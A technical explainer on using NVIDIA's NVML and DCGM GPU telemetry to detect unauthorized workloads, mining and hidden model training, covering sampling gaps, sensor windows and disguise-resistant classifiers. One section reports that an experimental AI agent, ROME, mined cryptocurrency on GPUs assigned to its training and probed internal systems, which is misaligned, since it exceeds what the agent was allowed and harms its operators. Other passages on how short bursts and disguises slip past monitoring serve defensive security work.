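# GPU telemetry from NVIDIA's DCGM and NVML as a security signal

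## What do NVML and DCGM measure?

The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) and Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) report how busy a graphics processing unit (GPU) is, how much power it draws, how full its memory is, how much data crosses its links and which errors have occurred. NVML is the lower layer, a C programming interface that comes with NVIDIA's driver. The *NVML API Reference Guide* presents it as a basis for monitoring, diagnostic and resource-management programs, and the command-line tool nvidia-smi gets its figures from NVML. DCGM is the layer above NVML and turns single readings into a continuous record for a whole server. NVIDIA advertises it for running health checks and diagnostics, setting power and clock policies, and finding out why a job runs slowly.

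Those purposes do not include catching intruders. The readings appeal to security teams because operators of GPU clusters already collect them, and because anyone who steals computing time or copies a model out of a GPU has to use the hardware that the counters cover. Testing is needed to establish whether such activity produces readings different enough from those of ordinary work, and the answer depends first on what each reading means. NVIDIA is almost the only source for the definitions, and its pages are sometimes inconsistent.

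### The parts of a GPU server

A GPU server is an ordinary computer, called the host, with one or more GPUs. A GPU does its computation in streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The A100, a common data-center model, has 108 of them. A program uses the SMs by launching kernels, which are functions that the GPU runs in many parallel threads. The threads are grouped into blocks. Each block runs on a single SM, which executes the block's threads in groups of 32 called warps. Each SM also has separate arithmetic pipes for different number formats. The most important pipes for AI are the tensor cores, which multiply small matrices.

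Each GPU has its own device memory, which holds a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) while the model runs. PCIe links the GPU to the host, and NVLink links GPUs to one another. Copy engines move data between device memory and those links without occupying the SMs. Programs allocate device memory, launch kernels and start copies through the driver, which is part of the host's system software. The driver also logs the GPU's faults.

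NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* lists DCGM activity fields for the video decoders and JPEG units, but none for the copy engines. A bulk copy out of device memory therefore shows up only indirectly, as traffic.

### From a sensor to an alert

NVIDIA's *Core Services*, a chapter of the DCGM manual, gives an example of a sample in which GPU 0 used 271.4 watts at a particular time. To get this figure, the driver reads the board's power sensor, and NVML returns the result to any program that requests it. On a server with DCGM, that program is usually the host engine, which NVIDIA's *Getting Started* calls a thin wrapper around the DCGM library. The host engine keeps the library running as a permanent background process.

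The host engine normally samples the GPU on a schedule instead of querying it for each request. NVIDIA's *Fields and Watches* explains that a client first registers a "watch", which specifies the devices, the fields, the sampling interval and a limit on how much history to keep. The host engine stores each sample as a record of the device type, device number, field number, collection time, value and status. A power reading might look like "GPU, 0, field 155, 14:02:10, 271.4, valid". The status matters because a missing value can have several causes, such as hardware that does not support the field or a host engine that lacks permission. The records are held in the host's memory and lost when the host engine exits, so anyone who wants a history has to export them.

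The usual exporter is dcgm-exporter, which converts the samples to text for Prometheus, an open-source monitoring database. According to NVIDIA's *Install DCGM Exporter*, it starts a host engine inside its own process unless the operator points it to a separate one, and it collects new values every 30 seconds by default. Prometheus fetches the text over HTTP, which gives it the latest stored sample, labelled with the GPU's number and permanent identifier. It then compares the value with the operator's rules. A security rule might raise an alert when a GPU draws more than 250 watts for ten minutes while the job scheduler's records, which come from outside DCGM, list no job on it.

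Metric names and placeholder values can both cause an alert rule to fail. Field 155 is now called DCGM_FI_DEV_BOARD_POWER_WATTS, but the exporter still publishes it by default under an older name, DCGM_FI_DEV_POWER_USAGE. A rule that uses the wrong name matches nothing and never fires. A sample line in NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter* gives one GPU's memory temperature as 9223372036854775794, which is a placeholder for a reading that DCGM could not supply. A rule that only compared this value with a limit of 95 degrees would immediately raise an alarm.

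### Four kinds of reading

The fields relevant to security fall into four kinds: device state, profiling counters, error events and process records. The table lists the main ones with their DCGM field numbers. The last column, based on NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics*, shows which fields an operator gets by default.

| Reading | DCGM field | Meaning | Exported by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | 203 | Percentage of the last sample period in which at least one kernel was running | Yes |
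| Memory utilization | 204 | Percentage of the last sample period in which reads or writes of device memory were under way | Yes |
| Device memory free, used, reserved | 251, 252, 253 | Amounts in megabytes | Yes |
| Device memory total | 250 | Amount in megabytes | No |
| Share of device memory in use | 254 | Used ÷ (total − reserved), from 0 to 1 | No |
| Power | 155 | Power draw of the board in watts | Yes |
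| Instantaneous power | 157 | Power draw at the moment of reading, in watts | No |
| Energy | 156 | Millijoules since the driver last loaded | Yes |
| GPU temperature | 150 | Degrees Celsius | Yes |
| SM clock, memory clock | 100, 101 | Current clock speeds | Yes |
| Graphics engine activity | 1001 | Fraction of time in which any part of the graphics or compute engines was busy | Yes |
| SM activity | 1002 | Fraction of time in which an SM had at least one warp, averaged over all SMs | No |
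| SM occupancy | 1003 | Warps present on the SMs, as a fraction of the most they can hold | No |
| Tensor activity | 1004 | Fraction of cycles in which the tensor pipe was active | Yes |
| Device-memory activity | 1005 | Fraction of cycles in which data moved to or from device memory | Yes |
| FP64, FP32, FP16 activity | 1006, 1007, 1008 | Fraction of cycles in which the pipe for 64-, 32- or 16-bit numbers was active | No |
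| PCIe bytes sent, received | 1009, 1010 | Traffic over PCIe, as the GPU sends or receives it | Yes |
| NVLink bytes sent, received | 1011, 1012 | Traffic over NVLink, as the GPU sends or receives it | No |
| Xid | 230 | Number of a driver error report | Yes |
| Process accounting | 205 | Usage statistics for individual processes | No |

Device state describes the board as a whole, and its two memory readings are easy to confuse. Field 252 measures how much device memory programs have claimed, while field 204 measures how often that memory is read or written. When a model is loaded but waiting for requests, field 252 is high and field 204 is near zero. DCGM's symbolic name for field 204 contains the words "MEM_COPY", and the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, a guide for users of a research cluster, describes the field as utilization of the memory-copy engine. The table instead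 uses NVML's definition, from NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t*, which is not specific to copy engines. An analyst who relied on the Kempner definition would mistake a kernel's heavy use of its own memory for a copy.

Profiling counters come from counting circuits inside the GPU. DCGM averages the counts over an interval, once a second unless a client requests a different rate, and NVIDIA's *Profiling* states that none of the resulting values is instantaneous. The scales differ between counters. A tensor activity of 1 corresponds to a tensor instruction every other cycle, while device-memory activity reaches only about 0.8 in practice, so a reading of 0.75 means the memory is nearly saturated. The two PCIe fields record direction relative to the GPU. Copying from device memory to the host raises field 1009, and loading a model from the host raises field 1010. Both fields count protocol headers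 as well as the payload. For NVLink, *Profiling* excludes headers from the count, but *Field Identifiers* includes them. This contradiction matters when matching a byte count to the size of a model.

On Linux drivers from version 418.43 on, reading the profiling counters requires administrator rights, so the exporter's container needs the SYS_ADMIN capability. Support for profiling fields also varies by GPU generation. The exporter skips any profiling field the GPU doesn't support, so two servers with the same configuration file can produce different evidence.

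The error events include Xid reports, which are numbered messages from the driver. DCGM also counts corrected and uncorrected memory errors (fields 310 to 313). These counts are cumulative, as are the energy reading and DCGM's PCIe traffic totals (fields 1091 and 1092). To measure the change over a given period, an analyst has to record a baseline before it starts and subtract that from the value at the end.

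DCGM's process records (field 205) link GPU activity to process IDs on the host. They are available only if the host engine runs as root or an administrator enabled accounting beforehand, and the exporter's default configuration does not list the field, even as an option. NVIDIA's *Job Statistics* describes a related function that summarises the processes and their resource use between the start and end of a job.

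### A GPU at 100 percent

GPU utilization is the number that nvidia-smi shows and most dashboards put first. NVML defines it as the percentage of the past sample period during which one or more kernels were executing. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second, depending on the product. The metric does not measure how much of the GPU those kernels occupied.

SM activity accounts for the size of the kernel, which NVIDIA illustrates with a simplified GPU that has N SMs. A kernel of N blocks that runs for the whole interval gives an SM activity of 1. A kernel of N/5 blocks that runs for the whole interval gives 0.2 because it occupies a fifth of the SMs, and so does a kernel of N blocks that runs for a fifth of the interval and leaves the SMs idle for the rest. The table compares these values with GPU utilization, assuming both readings cover the same interval, and shows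 that the two can differ widely. Its first row adds an extreme case, a single block on an A100, which has 108 SMs.

| Kernel | GPU utilization | SM activity |
|---|---|---|
| One block, whole interval, 108 SMs | 100% | about 0.01 |
| N/5 blocks, whole interval | 100% | 0.2 |
| N blocks, a fifth of the interval | 20% | 0.2 |
| N blocks, whole interval | 100% | 1.0 |

A forgotten test script can produce the same 100 percent utilization reading as a training run that uses the entire chip. An analyst needs both columns to tell a small, steady kernel from a large, intermittent one.

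SM activity counts a warp as active even while it waits for data, so a kernel that spends most of its time stalled can still score close to 1. NVIDIA considers a value of 0.8 necessary but not sufficient for effective use of the GPU, and a value under 0.5 a likely sign of ineffective use. Identifying the kind of work the GPU is doing requires the tensor and memory counters. NVIDIA ships a load generator for testing them. In its published run on an A100, the generator multiplied half-precision matrices at about 253 trillion operations per second. Graphics engine activity settled at 0.97 and tensor activity at 0.93, while device-memory activity stayed at 0.000 throughout. A kernel that only moved data within device memory could show high memory activity and no tensor activity. GPU utilization would be near 100 percent in both cases.

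Tensor activity is also ambiguous because it is an average over both SMs and time. A value of 0.2 can mean that a fifth of the SMs run their tensor cores at full capacity, that all SMs run them at a fifth of capacity, or that all SMs run them at full capacity for a fifth of the interval. NVIDIA recommends using SM activity to distinguish these cases, but the exporter leaves it off by default. Graphics engine activity is on by default but cannot replace SM activity, because it rises when any part of the engines is busy, as GPU utilization does. A team that relies on the default metrics has to judge the size of a load from tensor activity, device-memory activity and power.

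### What the readings leave out

None of the six items in a DCGM sample contains a program's code or the data it works on. NVIDIA calls the profiling metrics "interval averages, not a kernel trace" and says they do not identify the source line, kernel or instruction behind a value. To identify those, NVIDIA refers developers to a separate profiler, which competes with DCGM for the same counting hardware.

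File names and network destinations are missing for a similar reason. The PCIe counters measure how many bytes left the GPU, but not whether the host then wrote them to a disk, sent them to another machine or threw them away. DCGM has a few fields for NVIDIA's ConnectX network adapters, but they cover health, temperature, errors and the state of the adapter's PCIe link, not addresses or traffic.

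The hardware counters also don't identify the user. In a post on job accounting, NVIDIA describes continuous telemetry as "unaware of the resource manager or job boundaries". The exporter can label a reading with a container name or job number, but it gets that information from Kubernetes (the software that assigns containers to servers) or from the job scheduler. The readings are even less able to show intent, since a researcher's approved training run and the same run started with a stolen password could produce identical readings.

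### Three events and how to score a detector

Three events that a security team might want to detect are useful tests of the counters because each requires different information from them. An unauthorized workload is any computation that the GPU's owner has not approved, such as an employee's side project or an intruder's training run. Cryptocurrency mining is usually unauthorized too, but it is a narrower target because a miner repeats one kind of calculation for hours, and a detector can look for that pattern directly. An unexpected weight read happens when a program copies a model's weights from device memory, or from the files the server loads them from, when the service doesn't need a copy. Reading weights is otherwise normal, since the GPU reads them from device memory whenever the model answers a request.

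A detector takes the readings and flags some cases as suspect. Comparing its flags with the truth gives four counts: real cases that it flags (true positives, TP), real cases that it misses (false negatives, FN), harmless cases that it flags (false positives, FP) and harmless cases that it passes over (true negatives, TN). Three ratios summarise them:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real cases that the detector flags.
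- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its flags that are right.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless cases that it flags wrongly.

Precision depends on how rare the event is, while recall and the false-positive rate do not. Suppose a cluster runs 10,000 jobs in a month, ten of which are miners, and a detector has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It flags nine miners and about 100 harmless jobs, for a precision of roughly 8 percent. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.1 percent, precision rises to about 47 percent. The same detector's precision can be far above either figure in an experiment where half of the test cases are miners.

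False positive rates also depend on what counts as one case. Some teams can tolerate a rate of 1 percent per job. At 1 percent per sample, a GPU that runs only legitimate jobs and reports every 30 seconds would produce about 29 false flags a day from 2,880 samples.

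## How often are the counters sampled, and what do the gaps hide?

A value that dcgm-exporter publishes every 30 seconds may cover all 30 seconds, only the last second, or a few hundredths of a second. The period covered determines whether a short event leaves any trace in the record. This period varies by field because the driver, DCGM, the exporter and the database each have their own interval.

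### The interval at each stage

NVML measures PCIe throughput over a much shorter window than its utilization percentages. NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, a chapter of the NVML manual, describes the throughput call as querying a byte counter over 20 milliseconds. For power, NVML returns a one-second average on GPUs of the Ampere generation and later, except the GA100, the chip in the A100. For the GA100 and pre-Ampere chips, NVIDIA documents an instantaneous value.

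At the next stage, DCGM samples at the interval the client sets in its watch. The Lightweight Distributed Metric Service (LDMS), a collector that runs on clusters, passes its own interval to DCGM. The example in LDMS's *dcgm_sampler* (2019) sets it to one second, which is also DCGM's default for profiling counters. NVIDIA gives 100 milliseconds as the minimum.

The exporter still refreshes its values every 30 seconds by default, according to Netdata's *Nvidia Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)*, which the monitoring company checked against exporter version 4.4.1-4.5.2. Netdata advises users to collect at the same interval as the exporter. A database that fetches every 60 seconds would miss half the values from an exporter that refreshes every 30. Some collectors have longer default intervals, such as the 60 seconds given in Google Cloud's *NVIDIA Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)*.

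| Stage | Interval or window | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| NVML utilization | 1/6 second to 1 second | GPU product |
| NVML PCIe throughput | 20 milliseconds | Fixed |
| NVML power | 1-second average on most recent GPUs | GPU chip and driver version |
| DCGM profiling counters | 1 second by default, 100 milliseconds at the fastest | The client's watch |
| dcgm-exporter | 30 seconds by default | The operator |
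| Google's Ops Agent | 60 seconds by default | The operator |

### A two-second burst in a 30-second record

Suppose a GPU is idle except for one two-second burst of work, and the database stores one value every 30 seconds. If that value is an average over the interval, the burst always leaves a trace, though a small one. A burst of height H above the idle level and length d raises an average over T seconds by

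H × d / T.

With d = 2 and T = 30, the increase is a fifteenth of H. A burst that adds 300 watts raises the average by 20 watts, and one that takes SM activity from 0 to 0.9 gives an average of 0.06. If the burst spans two intervals, the increase is split between two stored values. The average also hides the burst's shape, because 300 watts for two seconds, 60 watts for ten and 20 watts for thirty all raise it by the same 20 watts.

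NVIDIA's published test of its load generator shows the same effect at a one-second interval. In the first non-zero line, graphics engine activity is 0.552 and tensor activity is 0.527, both about 57 percent of their later, settled values. The formula predicts this if the load started 0.43 seconds into that interval.

A snapshot covers only the last w seconds before the moment of sampling. It includes at least part of the burst if that moment comes after the burst starts and less than w seconds after it ends, a stretch of d + w seconds. For a burst that starts at a random point in the cycle, the probability is therefore about

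(d + w) / T,

provided that d + w is less than T. To get a reading at full height, the whole window has to lie inside the burst, and the probability of that is (d − w) / T. The table applies both formulas to a two-second burst and a reading every 30 seconds.

| Window of the reading | Chance of touching the burst | Chance of a full-height reading |
|---|---|---|
| Effectively zero | 6.7% | 6.7% |
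| 20 milliseconds | 6.7% | 6.6% |
| 1/6 second | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| 1 second | 10.0% | 3.3% |

At least 90 percent of such bursts would not appear in a snapshot field. With a one-second window and bursts at random times, it takes 22 bursts to reach a 90 percent chance that at least one appears. Scheduled bursts can be harder to catch. A program that wakes every 30 seconds stays at the same point in the sampling cycle, so the record may contain every burst or none.

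A short burst of work therefore always leaves a small trace in an averaged field, while a snapshot catches it only occasionally but often shows a large rise when it does. A 20-watt rise in the average would stand out on an idle GPU with a steady baseline, but not on one whose 30-second averages already swing by 50 watts as customers' requests come and go. An alert rule that requires ten minutes of high readings won't fire on a short burst in either kind of field. Sustained work is much easier to detect, because a steady load that runs for an hour appears in all 120 stored values of either kind.

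### Which exported fields are averages?

NVIDIA's definitions divide the exported fields as follows. The rows for device state assume that DCGM passes NVML's readings on unchanged.

| Exported field | Kind of value | Time that one value covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPU and memory utilization (203, 204) | Snapshot of a short average | Last 1/6 second to 1 second |
| Power (155), most Ampere GPUs and newer | Snapshot of a short average | Last second |
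| Power (155), A100 and older | Snapshot | Documented as instantaneous |
| Device memory (251–253), temperature (150), clocks (100, 101) | Snapshot | Moment of reading |
| Energy (156) | Running total | Everything since the driver loaded |
| Profiling counters, including PCIe bytes (1001–1012) | Interval average | The sampling interval |

Sampling is less likely to miss device memory use than the activity measured by the other snapshots, because programs tend to hold their allocations. A process that allocates 20 gigabytes and keeps them for five minutes appears in about ten consecutive readings, even if it computes for only two seconds.

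The profiling counters are averages over the collection window. For tensor activity, *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) explains that the GPU adds up active cycles and total cycles over that window and reports the ratio. The SM clock field, by contrast, is a point sample, even though the clock can move by hundreds of megahertz several times a second.

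Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA had to combine the two kinds of reading in their efficiency measure. It multiplies tensor activity, which is an average, by a snapshot of the SM clock as a fraction of its maximum. Take a GPU with a maximum clock of 2,000 megahertz, a tensor activity of 0.50 and a true mean clock of 1,600 megahertz. The correct result is 0.40, but if the snapshot is taken when the clock is at 1,900, the formula gives 0.475. Averaging over many samples reduces this noise. Over 608 production training jobs on H100 GPUs, the measure had a correlation of 0.78 with the efficiency reported by the applications, and some of the disagreement came from errors in the applications' figures. A security detector that combines averages and snapshots in one score has the same noise problem, and a short event provides few samples to average.

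Polling NVML can miss a short burst of PCIe traffic that DCGM records. Suppose a GPU sends data to the host at 10 gigabytes per second for two seconds and sends nothing otherwise. A script that calls NVML's throughput function every 30 seconds has a 6.7 percent chance of detecting the transfer, and otherwise records zero. DCGM's field 1009, averaged over the same 30 seconds, gives 0.67 gigabytes per second every time. The NVML function also does not work inside virtual machines that use NVIDIA's virtual GPUs.

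The window of a profiling average depends on how often the host engine samples the field, so the exporter's 30-second setting does not guarantee a 30-second average. If the host engine samples once a second and the exporter takes only the newest value, it misses 29 of every 30 seconds. Field 1009, for example, is a rate in bytes per second, despite the word "bytes" in its name, and NVIDIA's sample output shows a value of 33,011,804 for one GPU. If that is a 30-second average, the GPU sent about 990 megabytes in that time, but if it covers one second, the GPU sent 33 megabytes in that second and an unknown amount in the other 29.

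An operator can check this by running a two-second tensor load on an idle GPU with NVIDIA's load generator. On an A100, a stored tensor activity of about 0.06 would indicate an average over the full 30 seconds. If repeated runs mostly gave zero and occasionally gave 0.93, that would indicate an average over one second.

Running totals avoid this problem because the difference between two readings includes everything counted in between. A two-second burst at 300 watts adds 600 joules to the energy field, however far apart the readings are. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses these differences as its main energy measure, on the grounds that one-second power averages cannot resolve short phases of a language model's work. It uses the power readings, polled every 50 milliseconds, only as smoothed diagnostics. DCGM's cumulative PCIe fields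 should have the same advantage for traffic. However, a total shows only how much energy was used or how many bytes were moved between two readings, not when or how fast.

### Counters that take turns

A GPU has a limited number of hardware counters, and some profiling fields need the same ones. When those fields are requested together, DCGM multiplexes them, alternating between groups of fields and estimating each field from the periods when it was measured. On the V100, for example, SM activity and tensor activity cannot be measured at the same time, although an analyst needs the first to interpret the second.

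NVIDIA's command-line tool lists the groups for each GPU by letter and number. On the T4, SM activity, SM occupancy, tensor activity and FP32 activity are in group A.1, FP64 activity is alone in A.2, and FP16 activity is alone in A.3. DCGM can collect the A.1 fields together, but adding a field from A.2 or A.3 makes it alternate between groups. Device-memory activity, PCIe traffic, graphics engine activity and NVLink traffic have their own letters and never conflict with group A. The exporter's default profiling fields therefore need no multiplexing on a T4. A security team that adds FP64 activity to help classify workloads will get less complete data on tensor activity.

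At high sampling rates, multiplexing produces false zeros because DCGM returns zero for fields while it is still working through the groups. If half of the readings are false zeros, a true activity of 0.9 is recorded as an average of 0.45. A detector that treats zero as idle could miss a busy GPU. Comparing groups helps identify false zeros. For example, an SM activity of 0 beside a graphics engine activity of 0.97 is more likely a missing measurement than an idle chip.

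Gaps also appear when someone pauses profiling to run a developer tool. The pause applies to every GPU and every client of that DCGM host engine, and the profiling fields return blank values until someone resumes collection. A collector can tell blanks from real zeros with a test in DCGM's API, but if it stores blanks as zeros, anyone reading the database later can't.

### How much of the time does the power sensor measure?

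Outside researchers have examined power readings most closely, because they use them to calculate how much energy programs consume. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested nvidia-smi on more than 70 GPUs from 12 generations. They compared its readings with those of an external power meter on the 20 cards they could physically access.

Their test program alternates between arithmetic and sleep, so the GPU's power draw follows a square wave. The researchers set the wave's height by changing the number of SMs in use, and the length of each high phase by changing the number of repeated calculations. They first ran a fast wave and timed how long nvidia-smi's power reading stayed the same. The reading changed every 20 milliseconds on the V100 and about every 101 milliseconds on the A100.

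They then matched the period of the wave to the update period. If each reading averaged the whole period, it would be halfway between high and low power. This was true on an RTX 3090, but the readings on an A100 swung up and down, so its sensor was averaging only part of each period. To measure that part, the researchers simulated the readings for different window lengths and searched for the length that best reproduced the real curve. They repeated this 32 times at each of six wave periods.

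On the A100, the power reading covered only 25 milliseconds of every 100. Changes in the GPU's power during the other 75 can't affect the reading. NVIDIA describes the A100's value as instantaneous, which is nearly accurate, but a reader could easily assume that frequent polling gives continuous coverage. If a program's load repeats about every 100 milliseconds, its peaks may fall within the measured 25 milliseconds for a while and then drift out, so its power use appears to rise and fall over time even though the load is regular.

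The paper's abstract reports the same 25 percent coverage for the H100, but the detailed results tie the 25-millisecond window to the "instant" option. The default reading is a one-second average, which matches NVIDIA's documentation. Yang and colleagues describe that average as a running mean of the instant readings. If so, the H100's default value averages ten 25-millisecond windows per second, and three quarters of the second still goes unmeasured.

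On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU in one package, the window for GPU activity shrinks to 20 of every 100 milliseconds. The instant option also includes the power used by the CPU and probably its memory, so an alert on that reading could be triggered by work that didn't use the GPU.

Driver versions can change the averaging window too. On Ampere cards other than the A100, the default power reading was a one-second average before driver 530, a 100-millisecond average in driver 530, and a one-second average again afterwards, with the shorter window available as a separate option. A half-second burst of 300 watts can appear as 300 watts in a 100-millisecond window, but as at most 150 watts in a one-second window. A detector trained under one driver may therefore perform differently after an update, even if the workload and field name stay the same.

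The sensor's accuracy under steady load is better than its timing. In most cases the reading was within 5 percent of the true power, an error of up to 35 watts on a 700-watt GPU. The error was almost perfectly proportional to the power on any one card but differed between cards of the same model. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the tolerance of the resistor that measures the current. A security team can therefore trust a change on one GPU more than a small difference between two, and should set a separate baseline for each card.

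Short programs gave much larger errors. Across nine real workloads, energy estimates from a single run with uncorrected readings were off by 39 percent on average. The researchers reduced this to about 5 percent by repeating each program at least 32 times or for at least five seconds, adding short delays where the sensor had gaps, and discarding the earliest readings. A defender can't repeat an intruder's job, so the 39 percent figure is more relevant to a brief, unrepeated event. Both figures come from adding up power readings, so they don't establish the accuracy of the separate energy counter.

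More recent work on energy measurement still treats timing as the weak point. *Kareus* (2026), a system for reducing the energy used to train large models, puts NVML's sampling interval at about 100 milliseconds and warns of large errors at the scale of single milliseconds. To get a stable figure, it runs each piece of work repeatedly for five seconds. It also lets the GPU cool for five seconds between tests, because a warm chip draws more power and heat from one workload can distort the next reading. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an external measuring device, also lists low sampling rates among the main drawbacks of on-board sensors, even though NVIDIA has added instantaneous readings. Yang and colleagues measured the windows only up to the Hopper generation, so an operator of newer GPUs would need to repeat the measurements with their published test program.

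For most security purposes, though, the exporter loses far more data than the sensor does. A two-second burst spans about twenty of the A100's measuring windows, so the sensor registers it well enough. But if the database keeps one A100 reading every 30 seconds, the stored record covers only 25 of every 30,000 milliseconds, or about 0.08 percent of the time. With the H100's one-second average, it covers at most 3.3 percent.

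### What faster sampling costs

With one-second averages, a two-second burst always fills at least one complete interval, so at least one value shows its full height. But each field on each GPU then produces 86,400 values a day, compared with 2,880 at 30-second intervals, and would produce 864,000 at DCGM's limit of 100 milliseconds. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent per sample, moving from 30-second to one-second sampling raises the number of false flags per GPU from 29 to 864 a day.

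A collector can fill some of the gaps through NVML, because the driver keeps a buffer of recent power, utilization and clock samples. The collector can request every sample newer than the last one it read. NVIDIA recommends this over repeated polling because it gives more frequent data with less overhead. The buffer doesn't include PCIe traffic, and its utilization samples are unavailable on GPUs partitioned with MIG. The collector also has to read the samples before new ones overwrite them.

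Another option is to sample every second on the server but store only the mean and maximum for each 30 seconds. If the readings respond within a second, the 300-watt burst would raise the mean by 20 watts and the maximum by 300. Dividing 20 by 300 and multiplying by 30 seconds gives the length of the burst, two seconds. This calculation assumes a single burst of constant height, but even when that is wrong, a large gap between the mean and maximum shows that the load was brief or uneven, which the mean alone would not show.

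## Can the counters reveal a workload that nobody authorized?

A GPU that the scheduler has not assigned to a job should be idle, so the simplest test for unauthorized work compares the GPU's readings with the scheduler's list of allocations. If a GPU is busy for an hour while the list shows it as free, someone is using it without going through the scheduler. The test requires no knowledge of what the intruder's program looks like.

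### Busy without a job

NVIDIA has already built most of the data pipeline needed to detect unauthorized workloads, but used it to find jobs that reserve GPUs and leave them idle. A team at the company joined DCGM readings from its research clusters to records from Slurm, a widely used job scheduler, and used the exporter's job labels to match GPU activity to jobs. The team counted a job as idle only after a full hour without activity, because legitimate jobs pause to download software, load data or save their progress. The project reduced idle waste from about 5.5 percent to 1 percent. A security team can search the same joined records for GPU activity with no job attached.

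The security version can react much faster than an hour, because even a short burst of activity is easy to distinguish from the steady baseline of an unallocated GPU. The scheduler data limits how fast. NVIDIA's Slurm records had a resolution of five minutes, so a job that starts just after one update can produce ten 30-second readings before it appears in the list. A rule that waits for more than ten busy readings in a row avoids flagging these jobs as unauthorized. An analyst can later repeat the check with the exact start and end times from Slurm's accounting records.

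Some harmless activity will still trigger the rule, such as DCGM's own diagnostics, an administrator's tests or a process that outlives its job. An operator can list most of these in advance. The rule also works for individual GPUs within a server. If a job reserves two of eight GPUs and then uses a third, the third is busy without an allocation.

The definition of "busy" should not rest on GPU utilization alone. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) reports a test on an NVIDIA L40S, sampled ten times a second, in which a program that imitated a cryptocurrency miner drew 87.2 watts, twice the idle level, while the utilization reading stayed at 0 percent. NVML's definition implies a reading above zero whenever kernels run, so the cause could be a measurement fault. Whatever the cause, a rule based on power would have caught the program that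 a rule based on utilization would have missed. Device memory is a useful third condition, since an intruder who loads a model and waits for requests uses memory long before the GPU does much work.

### Misuse inside a valid allocation

Comparing GPU activity with a list of allocations does not reveal unauthorized work inside an authorized job. For example, ROME, an experimental AI agent from a laboratory associated with the Chinese company Alibaba, began mining cryptocurrency on GPUs assigned to its own training. Its developers were training it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions, so the comparison would have shown a valid job on a busy GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* quotes the developers, who called the mining "unauthorized repurposing of provisioned GPU capacity".

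According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic consistent with cryptocurrency mining.

The comparison would also miss an employee who runs a side project in an approved allocation, or an intruder who submits jobs with a stolen password. To catch them from GPU readings, a detector has to recognize the kind of work being done. Researchers have tested this for mining and for AI model training.

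### Recognizing training

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the most extensive test on NVML readings. It examines whether a regulator or cloud provider could detect training without seeing a customer's code, data or model. The paper's classifier separates training from everything else, including inference (using a finished model to answer requests).

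Training and inference load a GPU differently. Inference requires only a forward pass, in which data goes through the model once to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. It then updates the weights and repeats the cycle many times, which can make power and memory use rise and fall in a regular pattern.

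A simple threshold can't reliably separate training from other workloads. Rahman and Tajdari calculated the arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte of memory traffic, of 286 configurations that involved no training on an H100. Of these, 101 (35 percent) fell within the range for training. The researchers therefore used changes over time as well as the levels of the measurements.

They recorded nine NVML signals once a second:

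- GPU utilization and memory utilization
- device memory used
- power and temperature
- SM clock and memory clock
- PCIe traffic sent and received

The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop RTX 4050 to the data-center B200. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total, an average of five GPU-minutes each. There were 867 training runs, 421 of them disguised, and 352 inference runs. The other 185 included scientific computing, mining, rendering and idle GPUs.

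The paper is inconsistent about how many different programs these runs represent. The text gives 162, the counts in its table add up to 149, and figures in another passage add up to 152. The run totals agree, so this does not change the accuracy figures, but it leaves some doubt about the variety of the harmless work, since the paper counts 16 programs unrelated to machine learning in one place and 19 in another.

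Rahman and Tajdari cut each run into 30-second windows, with a new window starting every 15 seconds. They reduced each window to 166 numbers, such as the mean and spread of each signal, the growth in memory use and the strength of any repeating pattern in the power draw. They then classified each window with a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of comparisons, such as whether mean power is above a certain value, and the trees' combined output gives a probability that the window shows training. The forest was 98.2 percent accurate, compared with 89.8 percent for a simpler method that only adds up weighted features, so combinations of features carry much of the information.

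For the main test, the researchers divided the runs into five groups and repeatedly trained the forest on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Recall was 98.9 percent and the false-positive rate was 3.06 percent. The paper presents these figures as a baseline without disguises, but they cover 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, which must include most of the disguised ones. All windows from a run stayed in one group, but another run of the same program could be in the training data. When the researchers used only undisguised work and kept every run of the tested program out of the training data, average accuracy was 97.6 percent.

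The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. Trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, it reached 100 percent accuracy in eight of the nine cases. The exception was the B200, with 99.4 percent according to the text and 99.80 percent according to the table. The variety of training data mattered. A classifier trained on one data-center model scored above 90 percent on the others, but one trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50 percent on data-center GPUs. A detector trained on one workstation may therefore not work on a cluster.

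By default, the exporter publishes counterparts of all nine signals, but only once every 30 seconds. A window then contains one reading per signal instead of 30, which is not enough to calculate the spread or rhythm this method needs. An operator would have to sample every second, then either extract the features on the server or store far more data.

#### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier against attempts to hide training. In each of five rounds, they created new disguises that exploited the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained it on the results, ending with 20 families of disguise. A classifier trained only on ordinary work missed some of these families completely, while the retrained version detected every family it was trained on.

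Detection of unseen disguises is a better guide to security, because a real intruder can invent a new one. To test this, the researchers left one family of disguises at a time out of the training data. On average, the classifier detected 95.2 percent of cases when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 92.2 percent when attackers who did were included. Detection fell below 90 percent for five of the 20 families. The hardest cases came from attackers who knew how the classifier worked, with detection rates between 43 and 87 percent. For every disguise that spread the work over several GPUs, the detection rate was at least 99.6 percent.

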